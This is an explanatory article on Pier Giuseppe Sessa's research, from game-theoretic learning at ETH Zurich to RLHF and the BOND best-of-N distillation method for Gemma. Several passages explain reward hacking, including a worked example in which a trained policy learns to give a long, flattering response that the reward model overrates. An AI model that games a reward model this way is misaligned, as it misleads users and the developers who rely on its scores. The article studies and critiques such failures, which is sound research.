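# The research career of Pier Giuseppe Sessa, from ETH Zurich to Google DeepMind

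## Education, positions and field of work

Pier Giuseppe Sessa is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, where he works on training language models from human feedback. He is the first author of *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), which trains a language model to give in one attempt the kind of answer it would otherwise need many attempts to find. He is also a core contributor to Gemma, Google DeepMind's family of language models with downloadable weights. Before joining Google DeepMind, he studied and worked at ETH Zurich. He worked in control engineering and game theory before moving to language models.

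On his homepage in February 2026, Sessa gave his title as senior research scientist and described himself as "highly involved" in the post-training of Gemma. Post-training is all the training done after a language model has learned to predict text. It teaches the model to follow instructions and behave as its developers want.

### Engineering and the doctorate

Sessa earned a bachelor's degree in Automation Engineering at Politecnico di Milano in 2015 and a master's in Robotics, Systems and Control at ETH Zurich in 2017, both with honours. In 2016 he interned in Cork, Ireland, at the United Technologies Research Center, the research arm of an American engineering group.

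Sessa's earliest paper listed in dblp, a large computer science bibliography, is a 2016 preprint on electricity markets, which he wrote with Neil Walton and Maryam Kamgarpour while still a master's student. They studied the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism in markets where an operator buys power from competing producers. The mechanism pays each producer what it would have cost to replace its power with the others' next-best offers. No producer can gain by misstating its own costs, but several who coordinate their bids sometimes can. A 2019 paper with Orçun Karaca dealt with designing auctions that such coalitions could not exploit.

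In 2018 Sessa interned at ETH's Institute for Transport Planning and Systems, and the first of his three papers on train trajectories came out that year. Railways record their trains' positions and speeds, but the records have errors and gaps, and the positions often do not match the speeds. The last paper adds data on traction power and on the accelerations a train can physically reach, according to its abstract in the university's publication record (ETH Zürich, *Pier Giuseppe Sessa*). The power a train has drawn limits how much it can have sped up, and this limit helps most where position data are missing or unreliable, as in tunnels and canyons.

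He received his doctorate from ETH in September 2022 with a thesis on learning and efficiency in multi-agent systems. One adviser was Kamgarpour, his co-author since the electricity paper. She is a control theorist who heads the Systems Control and Multiagent Optimization Research lab at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, and she won the European Control Award for 2024, according to EPFL's *All LA news*. The other adviser was Andreas Krause, a professor of computer science at ETH who leads the Learning & Adaptive Systems Group, according to his L4DC conference biography, *Andreas Krause*. The group studies the principles behind reliable decisions from data under uncertainty, according to the science foundation Falling Walls. Between 2018 and 2021, Sessa assisted in two master's courses in control, Control Systems II, where he was head assistant, and System Identification.

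ETH's publication record leaves Sessa's organisational unit blank, so it does not confirm the natural assumption that he was a member of Krause's group. *DockGame* (Somnath, Sessa and colleagues, 2023), a paper on how proteins fit together, gives his affiliation as ETH's Department of Computer Science.

### Internships at Google and a first paper on language models

Sessa came to large language models through two more internships, at Google Research in 2021 and Google Brain in 2022. His first paper to use them, *Boosting Search Engines with Interactive Agents* (Adolphs, Boerschinger and colleagues, 2021), had eleven authors from Google and ETH. They trained programs to use a search engine by reading the results and trying again with a better query. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2022. A footnote credits part of the work to internships at Google by Sessa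 and two other ETH authors. The footnote gives no year, but the preprint's date of September 2021 suggests that Sessa was then at Google Research.

At each step the program uses the five best results so far to change the query. It can add a word, require one in the text or title of a document, exclude one, or give a word more weight. For the question "who is the green guy from sesame street", the program first requires the word "muppet" and then "trash", which leads towards Oscar the Grouch.

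No expert search sessions were available to learn from, so the team generated its own from questions with known answers, keeping a refinement only if it raised a score for the quality of the results. For a question about a British baking contest, the plain query returned pages on the American version of the show. Three refinements brought up the right series and raised the score from 0.040 to 0.552. The team then trained Google's language model T5 to imitate such sessions. It also built another agent on MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and trained it from scratch by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward.

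On questions answerable from Wikipedia, the MuZero agent beat a single search with BM25, a standard ranking method based on matching words. The T5 agent beat MuZero, and a combination of agents matched DPR, the neural retrieval system used for comparison. The T5 agent could more easily make use of a large pretrained language model, so its result does not show that imitation is generally better than reinforcement learning.

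### The move to Google DeepMind

After his doctorate, Sessa stayed at ETH as a postdoctoral researcher with Krause and Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, of the University of Milan. He worked with them and Pierre Laforgue on algorithms that learn several related tasks at once without being told how closely the tasks are related. In *Multitask Learning with No Regret*, Sessa, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2023) proved error margins for the algorithms' estimates that are tighter than earlier ones by a factor of up to the square root of the number of tasks, or about 4.5 for 20 tasks. Tighter margins matter because the algorithms use them to decide what to try next. The team tested the algorithms on synthetic data and on data from drug discovery.

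Sessa appears to have moved to Google DeepMind between the autumn of 2023 and early 2024, though his homepage gives no date. The multitask paper of August 2023 and *DockGame* of October 2023 both list his affiliation as ETH. *Gemma* (Gemma Team, 2024), Google DeepMind's first report on Gemma, published in March 2024 and revised in April, lists him as a core contributor.

Bylines are only loose evidence of when he moved, because authors often give the institution where they did the work, even if they have left by the time the paper appears. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) still lists him at ETH at the end of May 2024, after the Gemma report was out. *BOND*, from July, lists him at Google DeepMind, as does *Optimistic Games for Combinatorial Bayesian Optimization with Application to Protein Design* (Bal, Sessa and colleagues, 2024),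 from September. If the May byline was out of date, the October one may have been too. The evidence firmly establishes only that he joined Google DeepMind after his doctorate in September 2022 and a postdoc, and that he was working on Gemma by the spring of 2024.

### How a chat model is made

Developers first pre-train a language model on an enormous body of text, from which it learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one. The larger of the first two Gemma models was trained on 6 trillion tokens, mostly English, from web documents, mathematics and code. A model at this stage continues text fluently but may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, because text on the web often does.

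Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the developers train the model further on prompts paired with good responses, which it learns to imitate. For Gemma, people wrote some of these pairs and language models generated others. The model can be thought of as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible response to a prompt. The fine-tuned model serves as the reference policy, the starting point for the steps that follow.

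Examples show a model what a good answer looks like, but they do not show which of two passable answers people would rather have. So developers collect comparisons: a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. On many such choices they train a reward model, which gives any response a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B, then

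P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. If response A leads by one point, it has a 73% chance of being chosen, and if it leads by two points, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt doesn't change the predictions.

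The formula is not specific to language, and Somnath and colleagues used it in *DockGame* to train a model that ranks arrangements of proteins by energy. A model trained on the raw energies generalised badly because they vary widely between sets of proteins. Training on comparisons within each set avoided this problem.

The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model produces responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. What the developers try to maximise is

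expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The expected reward is the average score of responses drawn from the policy. The other term penalizes moving away from the reference policy, and the developers choose a number, β, that sets how heavy the penalty is. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. To compute it here, one draws responses from the policy, divides each response's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference policy, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if the two policies agree.

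The KL divergence also depends on which policy comes first. If the reference policy gives each of two responses half the time, and the trained policy gives one of them 90% of the time and the other 10%, KL(policy ‖ reference policy) is 0.37 and KL(reference policy ‖ policy) is 0.51.

The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. In a made-up example, one response in a thousand from the reference policy is long and flattering, the reward model overrates it by five points, and all other responses score the same. The best policy then gives the flattering response 0.27% of the time when β is 5, 13% when β is 1, and 96% when β is 0.5.

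In reward hacking, the policy gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward model rather than by giving better responses. This is more likely when the penalty's weight, β, is too small. In *BOND*, Sessa and colleagues name a second danger, forgetting, in which a model loses knowledge from pre-training as it is trained to increase its reward. The penalty reduces this risk too.

Simply choosing a large β doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty depends on the distance from the reference policy, regardless of the reason for it. If the rare response really is five points better than the rest, the model with β at 5 still gives it only 0.27% of the time, so this stage of training has achieved almost nothing.

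Nobody can compute the best policy for a real model directly, because the rescaling would require a sum over every possible response. Developers instead approach it in small steps by sampling responses, scoring them, and shifting probability towards those that beat a baseline such as the average score. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, does little more than that, and Sessa and colleagues cite experiments in which it outperformed the more complex PPO (proximal policy optimisation). They compare such methods by how much reward each gains for a given KL divergence.

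A policy can score highly by exploiting flaws in the reward model, so a trade-off that looks good by those scores alone can be misleading. The Gemma Team also used a highly capable language model to compare the new model's responses side by side with those of baseline models. They used these comparisons to tune the training and limit reward hacking. The language model has flaws too, but responses that exploit the reward model's flaws will not necessarily do well in its comparisons.

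Some methods do not use a separate reward model. Ramesh and colleagues build on the best known of these, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO rearranges the formula for the best policy to express the reward of a response as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference policy, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between rewards, so the shared term cancels. Developers still have to choose β, but they can fit the policy directly to people's choices without scoring any responses.

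## Research with ETH colleagues on games and worst cases

Before he worked on language models, Sessa studied games, which in mathematics are situations where several parties make choices and each one's reward depends on what the others choose. Drivers picking routes through a city are playing a game, because a trip takes longer if many others pick the same road. In his thesis, *Learning and Efficiency in Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), Sessa asked how a player can learn an unknown game in few rounds without doing badly in the meantime, and how much the group loses when every player looks out only for itself.

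The first question is hard because learning requires trying choices that may turn out badly. A driver who always takes the best route found so far may never find a better one, but experimenting with other routes often means slower trips. According to the thesis abstract in ETH Zürich's publication record, researchers had studied this trade-off extensively for a single learner, but much less for several learners who affect each other.

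### Regret and equilibrium

Sessa measured how well a player learns by its regret, the reward it lost by not having played the best fixed action in hindsight. After T rounds this is

R(T) = max over a of Σ r(a, b_t) − Σ r(a_t, b_t)

Here a_t and b_t are the actions of the player and of the other players in round t, r is the reward, and the sums run over all rounds. If a commuter spent 250 hours driving in a year, and driving the best single route every time would have taken 230, the regret is 20 hours. The calculation keeps the other drivers' choices as they were, although some of them might have reacted if the commuter had driven differently.

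A "no-regret" algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero as the game goes on, whatever the other players do, though its total regret can still grow. If the total grows like the square root of the number of rounds, it is around 10 after 100 rounds and around 100 after 10,000, so the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

An equilibrium is a property of all the players together. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its own action while the others keep theirs. A coarse correlated equilibrium is looser: it allows the players' actions to be random and coordinated, and requires only that no player would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed action. An example is a traffic light that lets each of two drivers cross half the time, since a driver who always went would sometimes crash and one who always waited would never get across.

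Sessa, Kamgarpour and Krause (2019) point out in *Bounding Inefficiency of Equilibria in Continuous Actions Games using Submodularity and Curvature* that if every player uses a no-regret algorithm, their play over time approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. The players don't need to agree on anything, because each only has to keep its own regret low.

### Learning an unknown game

How fast a player can reduce its regret depends on what it sees after each round. With full information, it sees what every available action would have earned. The standard algorithm for this case, Hedge, shifts probability towards the actions that would have done well. A driver using Hedge to choose a route would have to know how long all the other routes would have taken that morning. With bandit feedback, the player sees only the reward of the action it took. The Exp3 algorithm needs only this feedback,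 but it learns slowly when there are many actions.

In *No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games with Correlated Payoffs*, Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues (2019) studied an intermediate case, in which the player sees its own reward, with some measurement error, and what the other players did. In traffic, a driver would know how long the trip took and how busy the roads were. The team also assumed that similar outcomes bring similar rewards, so a road that takes 20 minutes with 1,000 cars on it would take about as long with 1,010.

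Their algorithm, GP-MW, uses this regularity to estimate what the untried actions would have earned. GP stands for Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value from the values at similar points and attaches a margin of error to each prediction. A function called a kernel, which the user has to choose, defines what counts as similar. After each round, the player fits the Gaussian process to everything it has seen so far. Then it computes an estimate for every action it could have taken against what the others actually did:

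optimistic reward = predicted reward + β × standard deviation of the prediction

The factor β is large enough that the estimate is very probably at or above the true reward. Rewards in this set-up lie between 0 and 1, so any estimate above 1 counts as 1. An action the player knows little about has a large margin of error and therefore a high estimate, which makes the player more likely to try it. If the action turns out badly, its estimate drops.

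MW stands for multiplicative weights, the rule by which the player changes its probabilities. It multiplies the probability of each action by

exp(−η × (1 − optimistic reward))

and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The step size, η, sets how quickly the probabilities move. Suppose that a driver starts with equal probabilities for three routes, their optimistic rewards are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the step size is 1. The new probabilities are about 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24. If the estimates stayed the same for ten rounds, the best route would reach 95%. The step size in the team's theorem is smaller, at about 0.36 for five routes and 100 rounds.

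The player draws its next action at random from these probabilities. If it always took the action with the highest estimate, an opponent might predict that choice and exploit it.

The three algorithms compare as follows, where K is the number of actions and constants are left out:

| Algorithm | What the player sees after each round | Bound on regret after T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | The rewards of all actions | √(T log K) |
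| Exp3 | The reward of the action it took | √(T K log K) |
| GP-MW | The reward of the action it took, with noise, and the other players' actions | √(T log K) + γ_T √T |

Exp3's regret bound is √K times as large as Hedge's, or about 41 times for 1,682 actions, the number of films in one of the team's experiments. GP-MW avoids this factor. The proof splits GP-MW's regret into two parts. The first is the regret the player would have if the optimistic estimates were the true rewards. Since the player has an estimate for every action, this is a full-information problem and Hedge's bound applies. The second part comes from the estimates being too high. It depends only on the margins of error for the actions played, and these margins shrink as data come in.

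The quantity γ_T measures how much there is to learn about the reward function, and it can be large. For one common kernel it grows like (log T)^(d+1), where d is the total number of dimensions in all the players' actions. Average regret still goes to zero, but with many players this could take an extremely long time. For short games with many players, the experiments are better evidence of performance than the bound.

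The main experiment used a standard model of the Sioux Falls road network, with 24 junctions and 76 road links. Each of 528 agents had to send a given amount of traffic from one junction to another by one of five routes. In this model, crossing a link takes 15% longer at full capacity than when it is empty, and 3.4 times as long at twice its capacity. The team picked 100 agents at random to learn over 100 rounds, while the rest always took the shortest route.

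Agents using GP-MW had much lower regret than agents using a variant of Exp3, and the network was less congested. They also did better than agents using Q-BRI, an earlier algorithm that needs the same information as GP-MW. The comparison with Q-BRI is more telling because Exp3 had less information. The team used Hedge as an ideal benchmark, giving it exact travel times for every route. When the team let more agents learn, congestion fell under Hedge and GP-MW but not under the other two algorithms, which learned too slowly.

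GP-MW also beat the Exp3 variant in random two-player games with 30 actions per player. In those games, however, the team gave GP-MW the correct kernel, which a real player would not have.

In the film experiment, the algorithm recommended one of 1,682 films in each round without knowing which of 943 users would see it. Its reward was the user's rating, estimated from a public collection of ratings. The users came at random in one version, while in the other an adversary running Hedge chose them in response to earlier recommendations. Sessa and colleagues compared GP-MW with two algorithms that don't randomise. GP-UCB picks the film with the highest optimistic rating from any user, and StableOpt picks the film whose lowest optimistic rating is highest. GP-MW's average regret went towards zero in both versions, but the other two algorithms' did not. Regret here compares the algorithm with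 the best single film for everyone, which is a modest standard because a real service usually knows who is watching.

### Games that change as they go

Each round of these games is independent of the last, but on a real road, a car that brakes now changes what everyone can do a second later. Sessa, Kamgarpour and Krause (2022) extended the same optimism to such cases in *Efficient Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Optimistic Equilibrium Computation*. Their algorithm, H-MARL, is given the rewards and learns how the players' actions change the situation. It uses the data so far to estimate a range of plausible next situations and, for each player, assumes the one that leads to the highest reward for that player. The H stands for "hallucinated", because the result is an imagined game that is more favourable than the real one. The algorithm computes an equilibrium of the imagined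 game without any real driving, and the players then try it out for one real episode. The data from that episode narrow the range.

The team tested H-MARL in a driving simulator with two self-driving cars and a third car whose behaviour the algorithm had to learn. A traffic program drove the third car in place of a human. When one self-driving car had to merge into the other's lane, the two completed 80.9% of their missions with H-MARL, averaged over all rounds of learning. They completed 72.0% when the algorithm planned with its single best prediction, and 69.9% with Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible next situation at random. At an intersection, the corresponding figures were 91.9%, 88.8% and 87.4%. After about 30 rounds, H-MARL's policies did about as well as policies computed with the third car's behaviour known in advance. The team also proved a bound on regret, but it contains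 the factor N^(H/2) for N players and H time steps. With two cars and 150 steps, this factor is about 4 × 10^22, so the bound is too large to give any practical assurance in a case like this one.

### What selfishness costs

The second part of the thesis is about the quality of equilibria. The usual measure is the price of anarchy, the best total value the players could reach together divided by the total value of their worst equilibrium. Earlier bounds mostly covered games with a finite number of actions. In a 2019 paper, Sessa and colleagues bounded the price of anarchy for games where players choose continuous amounts, such as advertisers dividing budgets among media channels. They assumed that the total value never falls when players put in more, and that it shows diminishing returns. They also assumed that each player's payoff is at least what that player adds to the total, and that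 the payoffs together don't exceed the total. The price of anarchy is then at most 1 + α, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly returns diminish. Even the worst equilibrium therefore achieves at least half of the best possible value, and it achieves all of that value if returns don't diminish at all.

Sessa also used this result to solve hard planning problems. If selfish players are sure to do reasonably well, a planner can invent a game and compute how its players would behave. In *Online Submodular Resource Allocation with Applications to Rebalancing Shared Mobility Systems*, Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues (2021) did this for the shared bikes and scooters of Louisville, Kentucky. Every night, five trucks each placed eight vehicles in one of 134 areas. There are about 43 billion ways to do this, too many to compare one by one, so the team treated each truck as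 a player that minimises its own regret. Each truck's reward was an optimistic estimate of the trips that would start in its area, and trucks that chose the same area shared the credit.

The team replayed the city's trip records for 2019 and counted a trip as successful if a vehicle was available within a kilometre. With the algorithm, 281,642 of about 417,000 trips succeeded, or 67%. Placing the vehicles at random every night gave 129,281 successful trips. Leaving them where riders had dropped them, apart from a random reset once a week, gave 106,594. The team had limited the fleet to 40 vehicles so that demand would exceed supply, and good placement matters more when vehicles are scarce. The records also contain only trips that people made, so they exclude anyone who looked for a scooter and found none.

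### Preferences of the worst-off group

Some of the same researchers turned to language models in a paper on group robust preference optimisation, presented at NeurIPS in 2024. One of them, Ilija Bogunovic, had worked on both GP-MW and the Louisville study. According to the publication list on Sessa's homepage, he and Bogunovic had also written a paper with Krause and two of their 2024 co-authors, Yifan Hu and the first author, Shyam Sundhar Ramesh. That paper was on distributionally robust reinforcement learning, which aims for good results even in the worst of a range of conditions.

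The method builds on direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy directly to people's choices. The loss for a pair of responses is −log(1/(1 + exp(−βh))), where h is the change in the preferred response's log probability since the reference policy, minus the same change for the rejected response.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pairs. If most of the pairs come from one group of people, the average mostly reflects that group's preferences. Ramesh and colleagues instead minimise the loss of whichever group is worst off:

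min over policies of (max over groups g of the average loss on group g's pairs)

They treat this as a game in which the policy minimizes the loss and the weights on the groups maximize it. At each step, the algorithm draws a pair from the data and multiplies the weight of that pair's group by exp(η × loss), with a correction for the group's size. It then rescales the weights and updates the policy, taking a larger step if the group's weight is high. Groups with high past losses therefore count for more in training.

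This is the same multiplicative-weights rule that GP-MW uses to move probability towards actions with high rewards, but here it moves weight towards groups with high losses. The algorithm has little else in common with the thesis. The preference data are fixed in advance, so it has nothing to explore, and it uses no Gaussian processes. Ramesh and colleagues adapted their proof of convergence from a 2009 paper by Arkadi Nemirovski and others, and cite none of Sessa's papers on games.

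The prompt includes the name of the group, so the model can answer each group differently and does not have to find one answer that suits everyone. Developers might fit a reward model in the ordinary way and protect the worst-off group only when they train the policy to increase the reward. The best policy is then the same as it would be without the protection, because the best answers to one group's prompts do not restrict the best answers to another's. For the protection to make a difference, developers have to apply it when the preferences are learned.

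Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on the small language model Gemma 2B, using survey data from Nigeria (572 data points), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). The full survey has 2,554 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as politics, religion and technology. For each question, the preferred response was the country's most common answer, and the rejected response was a random other option. The team used a variant of the loss that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses, because the original can push the probability of the rejected one towards zero.

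Over five runs, the worst-off country had a lower loss with the group robust method than with ordinary training, and the model ranked that country's pairs correctly more often. The losses of the five countries also moved closer together. The method shifted weight to the second and fifth groups, on which the model had been least accurate from the start. These are Egypt and Japan if the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists them. Japan has the most data of the five, so too little data would not explain its poor result. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the gap to the original model, which was less able to distinguish between answers for these groups.

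The proof of convergence does not cover this experiment. It requires a convex loss, which holds if developers retrain only the last layer of the model, but the team adjusted all the layers. The training pairs also keep only the most common answer from each country, although the survey records what share of people chose each one. The method can therefore help a country whose views are unusual, but not the people who disagree with most of their own country.

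The method also requires knowing who belongs to which group, and it helps little when the groups are of similar size and equally easy to learn. Helping the worst-off group can make the results worse for the others. For cases where they become too much worse, Ramesh and colleagues give a version that minimises a mix of the average loss and the worst group's loss, but they leave open how to choose the mix.

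## Best-of-N distillation

Best-of-N sampling is a simple way to improve a language model's answers. The reference policy generates N responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The method needs no training, and it increases reward a lot relative to how far it moves from the reference policy. But every answer takes about N times as much computation.

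Sessa and colleagues looked for a way to do this extra computation during training instead. Their method, BOND, trains a policy so that a single response has the same distribution as the winner of Best-of-N sampling. The paper has twenty authors, and Sessa is the corresponding author. The team published a revised version at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

### How likely each response is to win

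To imitate the winner, the team first had to work out how often each response wins. For a response y, let p≤(y) be the probability that a random response from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and let p<(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two different responses have the same score, then

P(y wins) = π_ref(y) × p≤(y)^(N−1) × Σ [p<(y) / p≤(y)]^(i−1), summed over i from 1 to N

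Here π_ref(y) is the probability of y under the reference policy. The second factor makes bad responses exponentially rarer as N grows. The sum corrects for the chance of drawing the same response more than once and always lies between 1 and N.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a shorter form of the same result, p≤(y)^N − p<(y)^N. This is the chance that all N draws are y or worse, minus the chance that all N are worse than y.

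Suppose that a model can give only three answers to a question:

| Answer | Reference policy | Best-of-2 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Middling | 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.347 |
| Good | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.590 |

With four draws, best-of-N returns the bad answer only if every draw is bad, which happens with probability 0.5⁴, or 0.0625. The probability of drawing no good answer is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Subtracting 0.0625 leaves about 0.347 for the middling answer, and the good answer is returned with the remaining probability of about 0.59.

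### Best-of-N sampling as a kind of RLHF

The best policy in ordinary RLHF multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(reward/β) and rescales. Best-of-N sampling does exactly this if β is 1/(N−1) and the reward is

log p≤(y) + (1/(N−1)) × log Σ [p<(y) / p≤(y)]^(i−1)

The second term is at most log N/(N−1), and the team found that it made little difference in practice. The remaining term is the logarithm of the response's quantile, its rank among the responses that the reference policy might have given. N plays the same role as β. Drawing four responses corresponds to a β of 1/3, and drawing 101 corresponds to a β of 0.01.

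This reward is 0 for the best possible response, −0.69 for a median one, and −4.6 for one at the first percentile. The policy therefore gains much more by replacing a terrible response with an average one than by replacing an average one with the best. At about the same time, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) reached a similar result in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*: Best-of-N sampling is essentially equivalent to RLHF with a transformed reward that keeps the order of the responses.

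Nobody can compute the quantile exactly for a real model, so Sessa and colleagues estimate it. They draw some responses from the reference policy, count the share that score no higher than y, and take the logarithm. (One line of the paper leaves out the logarithm, and a line in the appendix divides the reward by N−1 where it should multiply.)

### Two directions of KL divergence

Training then has to bring the policy close to the distribution of the winning sample. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it gives two ways to measure how close they are.

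The forward divergence, KL(winner ‖ policy), is large when the policy rarely gives the responses that tend to win. Developers reduce it by running Best-of-N sampling and fine-tuning the policy to imitate the winners. The backward divergence, KL(policy ‖ winner), is large when the policy often gives responses that are unlikely to win. Reducing it amounts to running REINFORCE with the log quantile as the reward.

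The two divergences can rank policies differently. With Best-of-4 in the example as the target, a policy that always gives the good answer has a backward divergence of 0.53, compared with 0.78 for the untrained reference policy, so it looks closer. But its forward divergence is infinite because it never gives the middling answer, while the reference policy's is only 0.56. Training on the backward divergence alone can make a policy lose its variety, and training on the forward one alone can leave it spread over too many mediocre responses.

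BOND minimises a weighted sum of the two, called the Jeffreys divergence:

(1 − w) × KL(winner ‖ policy) + w × KL(policy ‖ winner)

The paper writes β for the weight w, which has nothing to do with the β of the KL penalty.

### Repeating Best-of-2

This form of BOND still requires choosing N. A small N limits how much the policy can improve. With a large N, the policy may start to exploit flaws in the reward model, and each winner to imitate requires N draws. A large N also amplifies errors in the estimated quantile, because the formula raises the quantile to the power N−1. If the true quantile is 0.90 and the estimate is 0.95, the second factor in the formula is 18% too high at N = 4 and about 30 times its true value at N = 64.

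The team avoids a large N by repeating Best-of-N with a small one. In the example, Best-of-2 gives the bad answer a probability of 0.25. If a model learns this distribution, applying Best-of-2 again gives the bad answer a probability of 0.25², or 0.0625, the same as in Best-of-4. The probabilities of the other two answers also match. Ten rounds of Best-of-2 are equivalent to Best-of-1,024 if the model learns each round's distribution perfectly.

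Iterative BOND replaces the reference policy with a copy of the model, called the anchor policy. The model learns to match the anchor's Best-of-2 distribution, the anchor then becomes a copy of the improved model, and the process repeats.

### J-BOND step by step

J-BOND, the practical version, makes each of these steps cheap. For every prompt in a batch, it works as follows:

1. The current policy produces one response and the anchor policy produces two. The reward model scores all three.
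2. For the forward divergence, training makes the better of the two anchor responses more probable.
3. For the backward divergence, the policy's own response gets a reward of −log 16, about −2.77, if it scores lower than both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm subtracts the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probabilities under the policy and under the anchor, and then makes a REINFORCE update.
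4. The algorithm adds the two updates together, using the weight w. Developers can also add a further penalty, with strength γ, for moving away from the anchor.
5. The anchor's weights move a small part of the way towards the policy's. At a rate η of 0.02, the new anchor is 98% old anchor and 2% current policy.

The penalty of −log 16 replaces the log quantile because two anchor responses are too few to estimate a quantile well. If the policy's response has quantile q, the chance that both anchor responses score higher is (1 − q)². For a median response, this chance is 1/4 and the ideal reward is log 0.5, so the penalty must be 4 × log 0.5 = −log 16 for the average reward to equal the ideal.

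The match is only approximate away from the median. The average reward is −2.25 at the tenth percentile, where the ideal is −2.30, but −2.72 at the first percentile, where the ideal is −4.61. J-BOND therefore penalizes the very worst responses less than the ideal reward would. The team also tried giving a separate reward to responses between the two anchor responses, but saw no gain.

### Experiments on summaries

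The team first tested BOND on XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The reference policy was a fine-tuned T5 model, and the reward model, also based on T5, checked whether the article supported the summary. For each prompt, the team drew 16 responses during training to estimate quantiles and 32 during evaluation to measure the divergences.

Sessa and his colleagues ran BOND with N at 4, 8 and 16, and with w, the weighting between the forward and backward divergences, at 0, 0.5 and 1. Weighting the two divergences equally kept both low. It also raised the quantiles about as much as training on the backward divergence alone, while training on the forward divergence alone raised them less.

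Next, they compared these fixed values of N with iterative BOND, with the anchor updated every 1,000 steps. With a fixed N, the reward stopped rising early, soonest for the smallest N, while the iterative version kept improving. At a given KL divergence, however, the fixed and iterative versions gained essentially the same reward. On this evidence, iteration removes the need to choose N in advance and draw many responses, but it doesn't give a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

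### Experiments on Gemma

The team then used J-BOND to train Gemma 2B and 7B for conversation. On the 7B model, they compared the gradually moving anchor with one updated every 50 steps. The reward rose equally fast with both, but the gradual anchor kept the policy much closer to the reference policy. They also tried five values of w between 0 and 1, and equal weighting again gave the best trade-off. On the 2B model, a faster anchor raised the reward sooner, and the extra penalty slowed the policy's movement and improved the trade-off.

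The main comparison, on Gemma 7B, was between J-BOND and REINFORCE with the ordinary KL penalty, at strengths of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. J-BOND had a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than REINFORCE at every strength. The comparison does not account for the number of responses drawn per prompt, which was three for J-BOND and two for REINFORCE.

Most of the paper's evidence consists of such curves, and the reward in them comes from the same reward model that the policy trained on. The 2024 version also announced better results on benchmarks and in comparisons with other companies' models, but gave no figures for them. In the ICLR version, Sessa and colleagues published them:

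| Test of Gemma 7B | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| Against Mistral 7B v1 (−1.5 to 1.5) | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Against Mistral 7B v2 (−1.5 to 1.5) | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Against Mixtral 8x7B (−1.5 to 1.5) | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science (%) | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| MATH, competition mathematics (%) | 26.8 | 28 |
| Big Bench Hard, varied reasoning (%) | 53.3 | 54.1 |

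In the first three rows, Google's Gemini model compared Gemma's answers side by side with those of models from the French company Mistral. A positive score means Gemini rated Gemma's answers higher.

The paper calls J-BOND's lead consistent and significant. The lead is consistent, but most of the differences are small, and the table has no margins of error. The clearest gain is nearly nine points in school mathematics. The team also tested several checkpoints from each method and reported the best ones, which tends to overstate the performance of both.

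### Does it resist reward hacking?

Sessa and colleagues conjecture that BOND's reward is harder to hack than an ordinary reward, because it depends only on the ranking of responses and mostly discourages bad ones, but they don't test this directly.

The argument from ranking has some merit. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives a flattering response once in a thousand times. With β at 5, ordinary RLHF raises that share to 0.27% if the reward model overrates the response by five points, but to 96% if it overrates it by 50. Best-of-4 gives the response 0.4% of the time in both cases, because the smaller error already ranks it first and the larger one can't move it any higher.

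But ranking does not prevent over-optimisation when N is large. Best-of-1,024 picks the flattering response 64% of the time, and ten perfect rounds of Best-of-2 would teach the policy to do the same. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a proof that, for a given error in the reward model, Best-of-N sampling over-optimises when N is large. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, warns that a larger N makes it easier to find responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

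J-BOND increases its effective N as long as training continues. All its penalties pull the policy towards the moving anchor, so nothing keeps it close to the original reference policy. Developers don't have to commit to a strength of regularisation, which the team presents as an advantage, but they do have to decide when to stop training.

### Two methods from the same summer

In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024), Amini, Vieira and colleagues at ETH Zurich derived the same distribution and also trained a policy to match it. Their method, vBoN, uses only the backward divergence and a fixed N. Before training, it estimates the quantiles by drawing responses from the reference policy for every prompt. In their tests, the estimates hardly changed after 200 draws.

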